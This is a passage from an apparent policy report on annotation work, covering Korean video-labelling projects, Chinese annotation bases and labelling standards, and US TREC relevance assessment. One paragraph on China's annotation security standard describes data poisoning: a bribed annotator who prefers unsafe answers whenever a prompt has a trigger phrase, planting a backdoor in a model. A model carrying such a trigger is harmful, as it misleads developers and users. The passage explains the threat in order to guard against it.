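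Dropping the minimum might not have helped, since annotators could then have stopped after one label. You and colleagues think the minimum encouraged variety, and it may have done so compared with having no rule. A better instruction would specify what to look for, such as every vehicle in the clip. Managers at the excluded enterprise did something similar when they simplified the task by asking people to label only heads or only cars across many images. This method can cover one category thoroughly, but using it for 1,763 categories would take a very long time.

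Annotators can't take this shortcut in an ordinary preference comparison, because they have to judge the pair on the screen. The problem could return wherever a contract sets a quota and lets annotators decide what to count towards it. If a safety contract required six harmful chatbot answers per session, an annotator might find one trick that worked and reword it six times. All six answers would be harmful, but the developer would learn about only one weakness. Annotators who write their own prompts or list the faults in an answer have similar freedom.

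### A few people did much of the work

The median annotator completed 6,573 tasks, which seem to be single labels. The least busy completed 874 and the busiest 90,762, or about 11 percent of the roughly 800,000 labels in the study. Five people, including the busiest, completed more than 20,000 each, and together they must have produced at least 21 percent of the total.

For a ministry that wants a varied workforce to produce varied data, a headcount of the annotators would have given a misleading picture of whose judgements were in the dataset. People aged 55 and over made up nearly two-thirds of the annotators but produced only a third of the labels, while the eight men under 55 produced a quarter. The five annotators who did the most work were all under 55.

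The same imbalance could do more harm in preference data. Different people draw much the same box around a car, but an annotator who likes long answers and supplies 11 percent of the comparisons can noticeably influence the reward model. A contractor could cap the number of comparisons per person, but would then need more people. The ministry would also need to ask for each annotator's share of the work, since a list of hires doesn't show it.

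### Plum blossom and cooks

You and colleagues report large differences between the groups in some categories. The table gives their counts for three labels, with the rate per 10,000 labels in brackets, calculated from each group's total.

| Label | Women 55 and over | Men 55 and over | Younger women | Younger men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum blossom | 135 (8.5) | 118 (11.2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Cook (the job) | 14 (0.9) | 8 (0.8) | 394 (11.9) | 585 (28.7) |
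| Dish | 1,522 (96.3) | 641 (60.7) | 2,852 (86.2) | 918 (45.1) |

The rates matter because the groups did very different amounts of work. Younger women labelled almost twice as many dishes as older women, but they produced more than twice as many labels overall, so their rate was slightly lower. You and colleagues also conclude from the raw counts that women chose more kitchenware labels than men. The rates support this for dishes and trays, but older men labelled cups at a higher rate than older women, and the rates for skillets were similar in all four groups.

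The differences between groups in "plum blossom" and "cook" labels remain when the counts are converted to rates. Older annotators may have noticed blossom that younger ones ignored, younger annotators may have seen it but chosen a different label, or the groups may have had different clips. Random assignment should have made the clips similar, but You and colleagues assumed this without checking. If the system gave out several clips from one programme together, a single young man assigned a cookery show could have added hundreds of "cook" labels.

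Age is also hard to separate from employer. Most of the older annotators came from one enterprise, where colleagues shared tips, so a useful label could have spread among them for reasons unrelated to age. You and colleagues say they used a chi-square test, a standard check for whether differences between groups could be due to chance, but they report no results. The usual version would have been unreliable here anyway, because it treats every label as independent, and thousands of the labels came from the same few people.

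The researchers write that they left out the five workers with the largest workloads to balance the groups. But the group totals add up to almost exactly 75 times the average workload, so the table seems to include those workers' labels. One or two people could therefore have greatly affected the figures for the eight younger men.

The project's logs give a reason to suspect that background affects labelling, but no good estimate of how much. They contain no set of clips labelled by people from every group, so the groups' labels may differ because they saw different material. They also lack gold items, which would have shown which group was right where a right answer existed. People probably differ more in their tastes in chatbot answers than in how they name visible objects, but a ministry can't work out how much more from the plum blossom numbers.

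### How group chats settled unclear cases

One enterprise let the researchers read its group chat, which had 13 members and about 1,100 lines over the three months. The other enterprises refused on privacy grounds, so this group may not have been typical. Its members complained about faulty software and physical fatigue, and asked one another how to handle difficult clips.

One annotator asked whether to label a news reporter wearing a firefighter's uniform as a reporter or a firefighter. A colleague thought it didn't matter if people labelled him differently, because the model would resolve the inconsistency using the rest of the data. A manager collected opinions, asked the project manager and came back with a rule that he was a firefighter if he wasn't holding a microphone.

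The rule would presumably have made the labels more uniform, but it could also have led annotators to label a reporter without a microphone as a firefighter. If the category was meant to record someone's actual job, everyone who followed the rule would have made the same mistake. The rule was fairly sensible if annotators were only meant to record what a viewer could tell from a silent picture. You and colleagues didn't compare labels with known answers, so there is no evidence that such rulings raised accuracy. They also didn't measure inter-annotator agreement before and after the rulings, so the gain in uniformity is likely but unconfirmed.

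The colleague who didn't mind disagreement had a reasonable point, but it depended on several people labelling the same clip. The project seems to have given different clips to different people. If so, an unclear clip would get one label, with nothing to show that the label was in doubt.

The managers' daily checks were not an independent test either, because managers checked labels against criteria they had helped develop. An annotator who followed a bad rule would pass. Leaders of the enterprises met once or twice a month and passed questions to one another, and the project manager updated the common guidelines. This would have limited the differences between enterprises, although You and colleagues still found different labelling patterns.

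Even so, a chat full of questions is better than silence, because a manager can only fix a confusing category after hearing that it is confusing. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes a Bulgarian firm where annotators sorted faces into classes such as "Caucasian", "Latino" and "Korean". The annotator who managed the job thought it was easy because nobody had asked him about it. The researchers did not find the classes at all straightforward, so the lack of questions was little evidence of good instructions.

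Some problems never reached the chat because annotators blamed themselves. One North Korean defector couldn't find "basket" in the list and assumed that her South Korean vocabulary was at fault, when the category was actually missing. Language did cause other difficulties. Defectors and older annotators had trouble with spelling in the search box, and a 63-year-old man wondered how to tell a plate from a saucer or a dish.

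#### Variety and uniformity pull in different directions

You et al. want people from many backgrounds to bring more varied judgements to the data, and they want groups to limit individual bias by agreeing on rules. Those aims can conflict. The South Korean categories counted a soldier's beret as military goods, while a defector from North Korea might see it as just a hat. Choosing "military goods" makes sense for a South Korean product, but once the group makes that choice, the defectors' different view has no effect on the label.

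*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous video, uses annotator consensus as a reference point but not as objective truth, because judgements about what is normal or relevant can differ between communities. This caution applies even more when a manager has announced the consensus.

For preference comparisons, it would help to separate questions about the instructions from questions about particular answers. It is useful for annotators to agree that a wrong drug dose is worse than a rude tone. But if they also discuss which of two answers in the real task is better, the dataset may record the most persuasive person's preference 13 times. Contractors could let annotators discuss practice pairs openly and have them judge the real pairs privately.

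You et al. propose a general design based on what they saw, the "extended human-in-the-loop" model. In this design, a community of colleagues and managers supports each annotator, and visible improvements in the software keep people motivated. They did not test the design in an experiment or train a model on the labels, so its effect on data quality is unknown.

Several annotators noticed that the boxes had begun to follow objects more smoothly and wrongly concluded that their labels had trained the software. Developers had updated the tool without using those labels. You et al. think the belief made people work more seriously, but they interviewed volunteers recruited through the enterprises' leaders, so people who had quit or disliked the job were less likely to be included.

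Some experimental evidence supports encouraging annotators. *Exploring Intervention Techniques for Psychological Protection and Task Sustainability* (Lee, Seo and Song, 2025) compared several interventions among 200 crowd workers and found that motivational texts and videos reduced dropout and increased diligence. A contractor could therefore try honest encouragement, without letting annotators believe something false about the software. But annotators could not have determined through diligence alone whether the man in the uniform was a reporter.

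### Annotators on the CrowdWorks platform

Annotators at the social enterprises had colleagues, managers and three-month contracts, which many other annotators don't have. Lee's *韓国のマイクロタスク・ギグワーカー* reports the Korea Labor Institute's 2020 survey of 950 annotators who found work through the labelling company CrowdWorks. The survey wasn't specific to the government video project. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, CrowdWorks' clients included public agencies and the institute itself. Some respondents may therefore have labelled data for the state, but the published results don't separate them from the rest.

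The survey is still useful because, as Lee (2021) points out in *플랫폼 기업의 고용ㆍ노사관계*, hardly anyone had studied employment on South Korea's crowd platforms. It included only people who had done at least 50,000 won (about 45 US dollars) of work, so it left out people who tried a few tasks and gave up. About three-quarters of respondents were in their twenties or thirties, and 80 percent had a university degree. The video project's annotators were a very different group, with an average age of 50.

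Flexibility was the annotators' main motive. Respondents rated their reasons on a scale up to 5, and being able to combine the work with childcare, housework or study averaged 3.74. Earning extra income alongside a stable job averaged 3.18, an immediate need for living expenses 2.70, and building a career in similar work was lowest, at 2.17. About 59 percent also had an offline job. This suggests that many treated labelling as a sideline, so a ministry should not count on them to spend months learning a specialist task.

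CrowdWorks sorted annotators into four grades, from Silver to Gold Plus. In the top grade, 44 percent had an offline job, compared with 64 percent in the lowest. About 72 percent of top-grade annotators reported getting instructions from project managers by phone or message, compared with about 17 percent of Silver annotators. There may be good reasons for this, such as giving experienced people more complicated projects, but the annotators likely to need the most help get the least. In the video project, by contrast, managers gave feedback to everyone.

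Higher-graded annotators were also more likely to prefer simpler tasks, even though these paid less per item. The share who did seems to have risen from 22 percent in the lowest grade to 34 percent in the highest, so most experienced annotators still preferred something else.

The platform's rules may explain why simple tasks would appeal to people who know the system. According to Lee's outline of the workflow, annotators had to redo rejected items before they could request payment. An annotator who takes a difficult item therefore risks doing it twice for one payment. Someone who finishes 100 easy items with few rejections may earn more per hour than someone who struggles through ten better-paid ones. The survey results don't include hourly earnings, so they can't test this explanation.

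If this is right, a platform could have excellent annotators and still fail to get them to do its hardest work. This would especially affect preference comparisons, which are slow and may be sent back when a reviewer disagrees with a close call. A ministry that pays for "Gold Plus" annotators should therefore check which tasks they did.

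## China's annotation bases and labelling standards

About 140,000 people were labelling data in seven Chinese pilot cities by mid-2026, according to *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. South Korea's projects engaged fewer than 39,000 people in the last four months of 2020. The Korean ministry mostly pays for particular datasets, while much of the Chinese support goes to cities and companies, which then label data for technology firms. In China, the first party with a reason to check the labels is therefore often the firm that will train on them rather than a public verifier.

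### From seven cities to 39

China's National Data Administration, the central agency for data policy, named the seven cities in May 2024: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. More than 20 other provinces and cities have since promoted labelling, according to *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

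A national policy followed in January 2025, issued jointly by the country's main economic planning body (the NDRC), the data administration and the ministries of finance and human resources. *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) calls for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year to 2027. Growth of 20 percent a year would make the industry about 73 percent larger in three years. The document sets no other numerical target and gives no figure for accuracy.

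The opinions also address quality by calling for national standards on labelling quality, better software for reviewing labels, and certificates for annotators' skills. They ask officials to build up the bases, help leading companies grow through mergers, and strengthen the industry's capacity for "AI alignment", but don't specify what that capacity would involve. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the opinions, reads them as a plan for a high-tech industry with well-educated workers in place of large numbers of poorly paid ones.

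In August 2026 the data administration announced pilots in 32 more cities, bringing the total to 39. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities to support AI* (2026) lists manufacturing, healthcare, transport and robotics among the sectors. China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Liu Liehong, said the pilots would tackle bottlenecks in the industry and speed up work on datasets suited to real applications.

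In April 2026, the National Data Administration's draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* warned regions against blindly following the trend and duplicating one another's low-level projects. South Korea's auditors found duplication even among a few public agencies, so 39 cities with similar incentives will need close coordination to avoid it.

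### Bases, factories and brokers

Much of what outsiders know about working life in these places comes from *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025). The researchers visited 11 sites between July 2019 and January 2024 and interviewed 192 people. Of these, 102 were annotators, team leaders or supervisors, and the rest included managers, engineers, officials and journalists. The fieldwork ended before the government named the seven pilot cities, so the study covers the earlier local schemes rather than the national pilots.

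Wu and colleagues found that Chinese technology companies in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen send labelling to smaller cities in inland provinces such as Guizhou and Shanxi, a practice the researchers call "inland-sourcing". They seldom send it abroad. Rules on exporting data make foreign contractors impractical, and companies also worry that labelling tasks would reveal their plans to competitors. Local governments offer subsidies to attract the jobs.

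The work goes to three kinds of workplace. One is the annotation base, which serves a single technology company and typically has 50 to 100 workers. They receive 1,500 yuan a month (about 209 US dollars) plus piece-rate bonuses. Wu and colleagues write in one passage that the local partner employs these workers and in another that the technology company hires them directly, so the arrangement may vary. Knowing which is more common would be useful because the employer is the one who can retrain or replace a careless annotator.

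One of these bases opened in 2018 in a Guizhou community built to rehouse people under a poverty-relief scheme. The local government gave the company three years rent-free and subsidies for training and operations, and the company promised local jobs. At the government's request, the company gave priority to disadvantaged women, including middle-aged and divorced women and those with little education. Its work included finding refugee shelters in images for a United Nations project. The government also paid for a secure room with surveillance equipment where workers could handle confidential data.

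Recruiting for poverty relief, like Korea's hiring targets, suits simple outlining better than comparisons that need specialist knowledge. Wu and colleagues also report that companies like inland villages because close family ties and few outside connections help keep data secret. Secrecy is a sensible reason to choose a location, but it is unrelated to whether people there can judge a chatbot's answers.

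Labelling factories are larger, with roughly 500 to 1,000 workers, and serve several technology companies at once. A factory in Guizhou employed only vocational-school students on internships. Another, in Chongqing, mostly hired recent graduates and used four floors of a skyscraper that the local government provided free. The Chongqing factory selected workers for each project. It screened applicants for mathematical tasks by their marks in the national exam and asked them mathematical questions at interview. It preferred graduates in language or literature for writing dialogue.

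Interns can be a poor fit for work that takes time to learn. A supervisor told the researchers that labelling three-dimensional scans took half a month of training and another two or three months to master. A student on a six-month internship would spend around half of it becoming competent. Turnover would matter much less for simple classification.

The Chongqing factory also negotiated with its client to have workers on language-model data paid monthly salaries instead of piece rates. Each batch needed extensive rework, which would have cut the factory's earnings under piece rates. The change was meant to protect income, but it also removed a reason to rush difficult items. Wu and colleagues did not compare the labels before and after the change, so it is unknown whether quality improved.

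The third kind of workplace is a small outsourcing firm, usually with about 20 people, that takes contracts from technology companies and passes much of the work on. Brokers in smaller cities then look for even cheaper suppliers. At one subcontractor, interns earned 1,500 yuan a month plus up to 500 yuan in attendance pay and other allowances. Full-time workers earned a basic wage of 3,000 yuan plus up to 1,000 in commission. The researchers saw annotators' wages fall across the sector over the five years.

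Each additional subcontractor takes a share of the fee and makes it harder to ask an annotator what an odd label meant. Technology companies often agreed not to ask where the work went. A client can still reject bad labels, but will struggle to find out whether a confusing instruction, an untrained intern or someone clicking at random caused them.

#### Employed teams compared with crowds

A company with its own bases told Wu and colleagues that its data was 97 to 98 percent accurate, well above what most of its outside contractors achieved. The researchers credit the frequent communication between a base and its only client. Their explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figure is self-reported, and they don't give the task, the number of labels checked or the contractors' exact scores. The bases may also have had easier work. The contractors were outsourcing firms with their own staff,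 so the comparison is weak evidence about anonymous platform workers.

The academy considers full-time teams more accurate than crowds, because they have training, common procedures and quality control, but also more expensive. It says crowds work faster but vary widely in skill and diligence, so more and more companies use both. The academy is a state institute that knows the industry well, but it gives no measurements to support these judgements.

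A fair test would send the same items and instructions to randomly assigned employees and platform workers, then compare both groups' labels with known answers. Without such a test, the main argument for employed teams is that managers can correct people quickly. Managers in the Korean video project could do this too, but its annotators still had reasons to leave the vans and trees unlabelled.

The case for annotation bases may be even weaker for preference comparisons. The academy lists greater diversity among the strengths of crowdsourcing. Fifty colleagues from one village who ask the same team leader about hard cases will probably agree more than 50 strangers would. Their agreement is useful for labelling whether a shelter has a roof, but much less useful to a developer who wants to know which answers the public finds helpful.

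### What the support rewards

Most of the instruments lower the cost of labelling or increase the number of people doing it. The table sets out the main ones.

| Instrument | Example | What it directly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and running costs | Three years without rent at the Guizhou base | Opening a workplace and hiring locally |
| Training subsidies | Baoding includes labelling in its subsidised vocational training | Having more trained workers |
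| Vouchers and tax relief | Vouchers for data, algorithms and computing power; deductions for research spending | Investment and lower costs |
| Public procurement | The 2025 opinions promote labelling as a category of government purchase | Whatever each contract specifies |
| Capability ratings | Shenyang has rules for grading labelling companies and industrial parks | Meeting the rating criteria |
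| Dataset evaluation | Baoding has set up a platform for evaluating industry datasets | Good results in the evaluation, if money or sales depend on them |

Procurement could reward accuracy most directly, because a public buyer can inspect a sample and withhold payment. The opinions don't require this, however, and a ministry that bought labels by volume at the lowest price would also be following them. Ratings are less direct, because a firm with good software and certified staff can earn a high grade and then give a rushed project to its newest recruits.

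Local targets can also encourage volume. According to the academy, Changsha's plan aims for more than 2,500 terabytes of labelled data, at least eight high-quality industry datasets and related business worth 10 billion yuan by 2026. An official could check the amount of data and the value of the business from company reports, but someone would have to look at the labels to check the quality of the datasets.

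### What counts as high quality

China had about 120,000 "high-quality" datasets at the end of June 2026, totalling more than 1,565 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), Xinhua reported. The total volume had grown by more than 60 percent in three months. The announcement doesn't include an error rate or the criteria for counting a dataset as high-quality.

Volume is a particularly bad measure of preference data. A prompt and two answers totalling 1,200 Chinese characters take up less than four kilobytes, so a million comparisons would take up about as much space as a two-hour high-definition film. A city that wanted to raise its total volume would gain far more by labelling surveillance video than by hiring doctors to compare medical answers.

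In early 2025 the seven cities had labelled 17.3 petabytes and employed 58,000 annotators, according to the academy. Xinhua later reported more than 119 petabytes and 140,000 people. The volume grew almost sevenfold while the workforce grew about 2.4 times. Software that drafts labels could account for the difference, as could a shift to video or less time spent on each item. The volumes also appear to be running totals, which would rise even if nobody worked any faster.

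The April 2026 National Data Administration draft defines a high-quality industry dataset as one that developers can use directly to build and train models and that improves the resulting applications. It also lists complete structure, varied content, accurate labels and suitability for models as quality standards. It proposes judging datasets by inspecting the data and by checking how models perform after using it. Every region would accept the result of a single evaluation. The agency issued a final version on 8 June.

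Testing a model is a good addition because it can expose faults that a file inspection would miss. For example, a classifier trained on Korea's mismatched labels would probably have failed to learn. But the test's value depends on its questions. If the evaluators prefer long answers, a reward model trained on annotators with the same preference will score well. The draft also sets no minimum accuracy and calls for faster work on national standards for quality evaluation, so officials were already counting high-quality datasets before the common way of measuring quality was finished.

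Some buyers set numerical quality requirements. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets wanted for AI projects, specifies 99 percent labelling accuracy for one set of videos and simulations of people handling objects. The bureau's earlier list, from March, specifies 99 percent accuracy for robot data and mentions a 2 percent rate of substandard data for another set. The lists don't show whether any supplier met these requirements. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 percent of labels are wrong, an inspector would have to check about 300 at random and find no errors.

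A 99 percent accuracy target makes sense for labelling the position of a robot's gripper, but not for close preference comparisons. Two careful people might agree on only 61 percent of those, as in the earlier example, and no inspector could say who was wrong when they disagreed. A contractor could still reach 99 percent by counting a label as accurate whenever it matched the reviewer's choice, but the figure would then measure how well annotators had learned the reviewer's taste.

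The methods that the draft encourages include labelling by one model and verification by another, with no person involved. If both models learned from similar data, the second could share the first's mistakes and fail to catch them. Measuring the error rate independently would require people with the relevant knowledge to check a random sample. Neither Xinhua nor the academy reports such a rate for the datasets they count.

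### The safety standard for annotation

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear labelling instructions, train annotators and ensure accuracy. According to Wu and colleagues, these requirements led many companies to work more closely with annotation bases, where they could trace each annotator's work.

A national standard sets security requirements for annotating generative AI data. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration published a draft for comment, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), in April 2024, which CSET later translated. The final text, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), appeared in April 2025 and took effect that November. Its drafters included the national cybersecurity emergency centre,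 universities and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei.

According to the introduction to the final text, the standard is needed because incomplete instructions, poor staff management and unclear checks can put new hazards into a model. The standard is also meant to prevent theft, leaks and data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants harmful examples. For example, an annotator could take a bribe to prefer unsafe answers whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. A model could learn that pattern from a fairly small number of labels, and a developer might not notice until someone used the phrase.

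#### How an item passes through the system

Annotators must first complete safety training and pass a test. Under the final text, the test covers relevant laws, the labelling rules, the software, data security and the ability to recognise safety risks. It doesn't have to cover the subject being labelled. Annotators who fail a later retest lose permission to work, at least temporarily. The organiser must assign roles by ability but decides how to define it.

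In one of the standard's examples, a user asks for help downloading pirated software. The annotator marks a refusal that suggests legal alternatives as the positive answer, and an answer that offers download links as the negative one. A reviewer other than the annotator must then check the label. If several annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision to accept the item, send it back for relabelling or remove it from the dataset. A supervisor spot-checks everyone's work.

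At least one reviewer must approve every safety item. If more than 5 percent of the safety items fail, the organiser has to discard the batch. For a batch with 1,000 safety items, the limit is 50 failures. The reviewer can work for the same company as the annotator, and that company has a financial interest in keeping recorded failures within the limit. Under the final text, randomly chosen annotators who did not work on the batch verify a sample, which partly guards against this.

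The final version differs from the draft in several ways.

| Matter | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety items | At least 30 percent of fine-tuning data | At least 3 percent of all labelled data |
| Recommended minimum for each risk | None | 200 items |
| Division of roles | Nobody may hold two roles in the same task | The annotator and reviewer must be different people |
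| Manual verification | By reviewers | By annotators who did not work on the batch |
| Labelling software | Preferably Chinese-made | No such preference |

The new minimum of 200 items for each risk offsets some of the cut from 30 to 3 percent. There are 31 listed risks, so the minimum would come to 6,200 items if no item counted towards more than one risk. That is 31 percent of a dataset with 20,000 items. The 3 percent recommendation exceeds 6,200 items only in datasets with more than roughly 207,000 items.

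The examples also changed. Both versions include a request for an introduction to Beijing, with a long, glowing description as the positive answer. In the draft, the negative answer was two short sentences calling the city important, charming and worth a visit. Nothing in it was clearly wrong, so an annotator could easily have concluded that longer answers are better. In the final text, the negative answer tells the user to visit Nanjing instead, with a note that this fails the requirement to be useful. This is a much better example because the negative answer's fault is no longer just brevity.

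The standard requires organisers to record every correction, including the original and new labels, the details of the people who made them, and the times. A company could use these records to calculate how often reviewers changed each annotator's work, but the final text doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't require gold items, a minimum overlap between annotators or a measure of inter-annotator agreement, and it has no rules on pay. A project could comply with one annotator and one reviewer per item, both paid by the piece.

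Arbitration suits questions of fact or law better than questions of taste. If two careful annotators agree on 61 percent of close pairs, one arbitrator would decide the other 39 percent, and the reward model would be trained only on the final labels. The organiser has to keep arbitration records, so a developer could recover the disagreements if the records included the annotators' original choices.

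### Politically prescribed labels

Annotators have to learn the risks listed in a companion standard on generative-AI services, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Many of the 31 risks would fit in a private company's safety guidelines, such as promoting violence, discriminating by sex or health, revealing personal information, and endangering someone's physical or mental health. Others are listed to protect the political order, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. The draft annotation standard had nearly the same list in an appendix. According to CSET's editors, that draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

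Harm to the national image is especially hard to separate from ordinary criticism, since an accurate answer can be unflattering. In a hypothetical example, a user asks what residents disliked about a city's pandemic lockdown. Answer A describes the authorities' relief work, while Answer B accurately summarises the residents' complaints. Three of the five annotators privately think B is better because it answers the question. But all five have learned in training that answers like B harm the national image, so they choose A. The reviewer approves, and nobody calls the arbitrator.

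The labels are perfectly reliable and are a valid record of whether an answer follows the rule, but they misrepresent what the annotators prefer. The error would also be large in a reward model. If 98 percent of annotators chose A over B in many such pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula would put A about 3.9 points ahead. If the labels reflected the annotators' private preferences, with 40 percent favouring A and 60 percent favouring B, A would be 0.4 points behind. Adding annotators with the same training would make the model's estimate more precise without correcting the error.

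A defender of the standard could reply that all safety labelling overrides personal taste. Developers elsewhere also tell annotators to reject instructions for making poison, whatever they personally think, and few people would want that decided by a vote. This argument is reasonable for much of the list, but weaker for the lockdown question, where the rule excludes a truthful and useful answer to protect the state's reputation. Annotators who disagree with the rule also can't record their disagreement in their labels.

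Developers could limit the confusion by marking which labels follow a rule and which record an annotator's choice. The final annotation standard makes this easier for safety data, because it requires separate instructions for safety and ordinary labelling and recommends storing safety data separately. But ordinary data must not contain any of the listed risks, so the political limits apply there too.

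The penalties for failing a spot check encourage caution on sensitive subjects. If the check finds inaccurate content in ordinary data, the organiser must have it relabelled, but if it finds illegal or harmful content, the organiser must discard the batch. A manager who is unsure about a question on recent history therefore has good reason to drop it, even if the answer is probably acceptable. If many managers do the same, the dataset will have few examples of how to discuss such subjects well.

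To keep models from refusing too much, the companion standard requires providers to have a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should answer. The topics include China's political system, beliefs, history and image. This test can catch a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all. But it checks only for refusal, so a model that answered the lockdown question by describing the relief work could pass.

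## Relevance judgments and language corpora paid for by the US government

China's annotation standard doesn't require companies to publish how often annotators agree. Since around 1990, US agencies have paid for labelling projects that did publish this, largely because researchers ran them and wanted to know how far they could trust the labels. These projects are mostly historical, and their labels were made for search engines and language software; none were preference comparisons. But the researchers had several people label the same items, and in one case they measured how much the disagreement mattered.

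### How TREC builds an answer key

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual test of search systems run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. NIST gives every team the same documents and questions, called "topics", and each team's system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. Assessors decide which documents are relevant, and NIST scores the systems against those relevance judgments.

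Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)* describes the 1995 round, which NIST sponsored jointly with the defence research agency DARPA. Assessors brought in about 150 one-sentence questions, including one on Quebec's chances of independence from Canada. NIST kept 50, rejecting questions that seemed ambiguous or had too many relevant documents. With a few exceptions, the assessor who wrote a question also judged the documents for it. This helps validity, because the person who wrote a question knows best what they wanted to find out.

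TREC's assessors are paid contractors. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that one search task typically takes six of them two to four weeks, and that NIST has to train and monitor them. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, describe them as retired intelligence analysts, who spent their careers judging whether documents were relevant to a question.

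Nobody could read the more than 500,000 documents in the TREC-4 collection for each topic, so NIST used pooling, which meant merging the top 100 documents from each submitted list and removing duplicates. In the main search task this could have produced 4,000 documents per topic, but the lists overlapped so much that the average was 1,345. Assessors found about 115 of those relevant.

NIST treats every document outside the pool as not relevant. Harman reports that, to test this assumption at TREC-3, assessors judged the next 100 documents from each system. They found a median of 30 more relevant documents per topic, compared with an average of 146 in the original pools. This was only about one new relevant document per system, so the omissions barely favoured any system over another.

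### Different assessors, nearly the same ranking

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) asked whether the measured effectiveness of retrieval systems depended on who judged the documents. Two more assessors rejudged a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 non-relevant documents for each TREC-4 topic. She then measured overlap, which here means the number of documents that both assessors called relevant as a share of those that at least one of them did, not the number of annotators per item.

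*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalyses the same judgments, gives her overlap figures as 0.421 for one additional assessor and 0.494 for the other. The overlaps for the full pools were probably lower, and the reanalysis estimates them at 0.295 and 0.350. The sample held most of the documents that the original assessor had accepted but only about 14 percent of the rest, so it missed many that only the additional assessor would have accepted.

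Raw agreement makes the assessors look much more consistent. By the same estimates, out of every 1,000 documents in the pool, the original assessor and the first additional one both accepted 42 and both rejected 870. They agreed on 91 percent, mostly because so many documents were plainly irrelevant. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.44. All three assessors gave the same answer for 72 percent of the documents in the rejudged samples, a level of agreement Harman called "remarkably high". A ministry could publish either Harman's figure or Voorhees's for the same work, and its choice would give readers opposite ideas of the work's quality.

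Voorhees then ranked the systems again and again, using different combinations of the three assessors' judgments. She compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. NIST reported a mean of 0.938. The 33 systems that searched the full TREC-4 collection form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that only about 16 changed order.

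#### Why the ranking survives

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Systems X and Y each return ten documents per topic, and the original assessor accepts an average of six of X's and four of Y's. At the rates in the reanalysis, another assessor would accept about 51 percent of the documents that the original assessor accepted and 5 percent of the others. X's average would fall to about 3.3 and Y's to about 2.4, so X would still lead.

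On a single topic, the new assessor would put system Y ahead about one time in five. Over 48 topics, this would happen less than once in a thousand tries, provided the systems return different documents and the disagreements are independent. The comparison between systems is stable, but the absolute score changes with the assessor, which is why Voorhees calls it "not meaningful" in the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*.

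New relevance judgments are more likely to reverse the ranking of two systems when their scores are close. If the original assessor had accepted 5.1 of system X's documents and 4.9 of system Y's, new judgments would reverse their order about a third of the time.

It also fails when the errors are connected to the systems. In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and two colleagues picked documents at random from the pool and labelled them relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst, because much of their advantage came from finding relevant documents that the others had missed. The 2012 reanalysis cites a real case from TREC's legal search task, where people did much of the searching by hand. Correcting the assessors' errors in that task changed the relative scores considerably.

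A simulation that the reanalysis also cites found that lenient assessors are riskier than strict ones. This may be because irrelevant documents far outnumber relevant ones. In TREC-4, wrongly rejecting a tenth of the 115 relevant documents would lose about 12 of them, while wrongly accepting a tenth of the other 1,230 would add 123 irrelevant ones, enough to outnumber the relevant ones.

Much of this also applies to preference comparisons used to rank chatbots. Individual disagreements would largely average out over many prompts, so a public body could get a sound ranking from annotators who agreed only 61 percent of the time on close pairs. But more prompts wouldn't correct a shared preference for long answers. To average out random errors, a developer training a reward model also needs far more labels than an evaluator does.

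#### What has changed at TREC

TREC still runs, but in some recent tasks the topics come from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, often with no explanation of what the searcher wanted, and assessors grade short passages on a four-point scale. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's test under these conditions in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Eight academics who study search rejudged 43 topics from 2019, with two of them judging each topic.

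Overlap was only 0.15 on the four-point scale. One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One annotator imagined that the searcher was a patient's sibling, while the other imagined someone who knew the medical terms and only wanted the connection between the two conditions. The second annotator rejected nearly everything. Both readings are reasonable, and a topic's author could have explained in a sentence which one was intended.

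The system rankings were still close, with a tau of 0.897, but some systems built on language models dropped sharply under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues also scored the human annotators as if they were search systems, and the annotators reached about 0.81 out of 1 against the original labels. The best systems were already at 0.78 to 0.80. Above the annotators' score, a higher score might only mean that a system had learned the original assessors' habits.

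### Correcting a machine's grammar tags

Software drafted labels for the Penn Treebank, a corpus of more than 4.5 million words of American English, and people corrected them, an early version of a practice that is now common. Annotators marked each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and bracketed the phrases in many of the sentences. The report form for *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) lists DARPA and the Air Force's research office as funders. Developers now train language models mainly on unlabelled text, so they depend much less on corpora like this.

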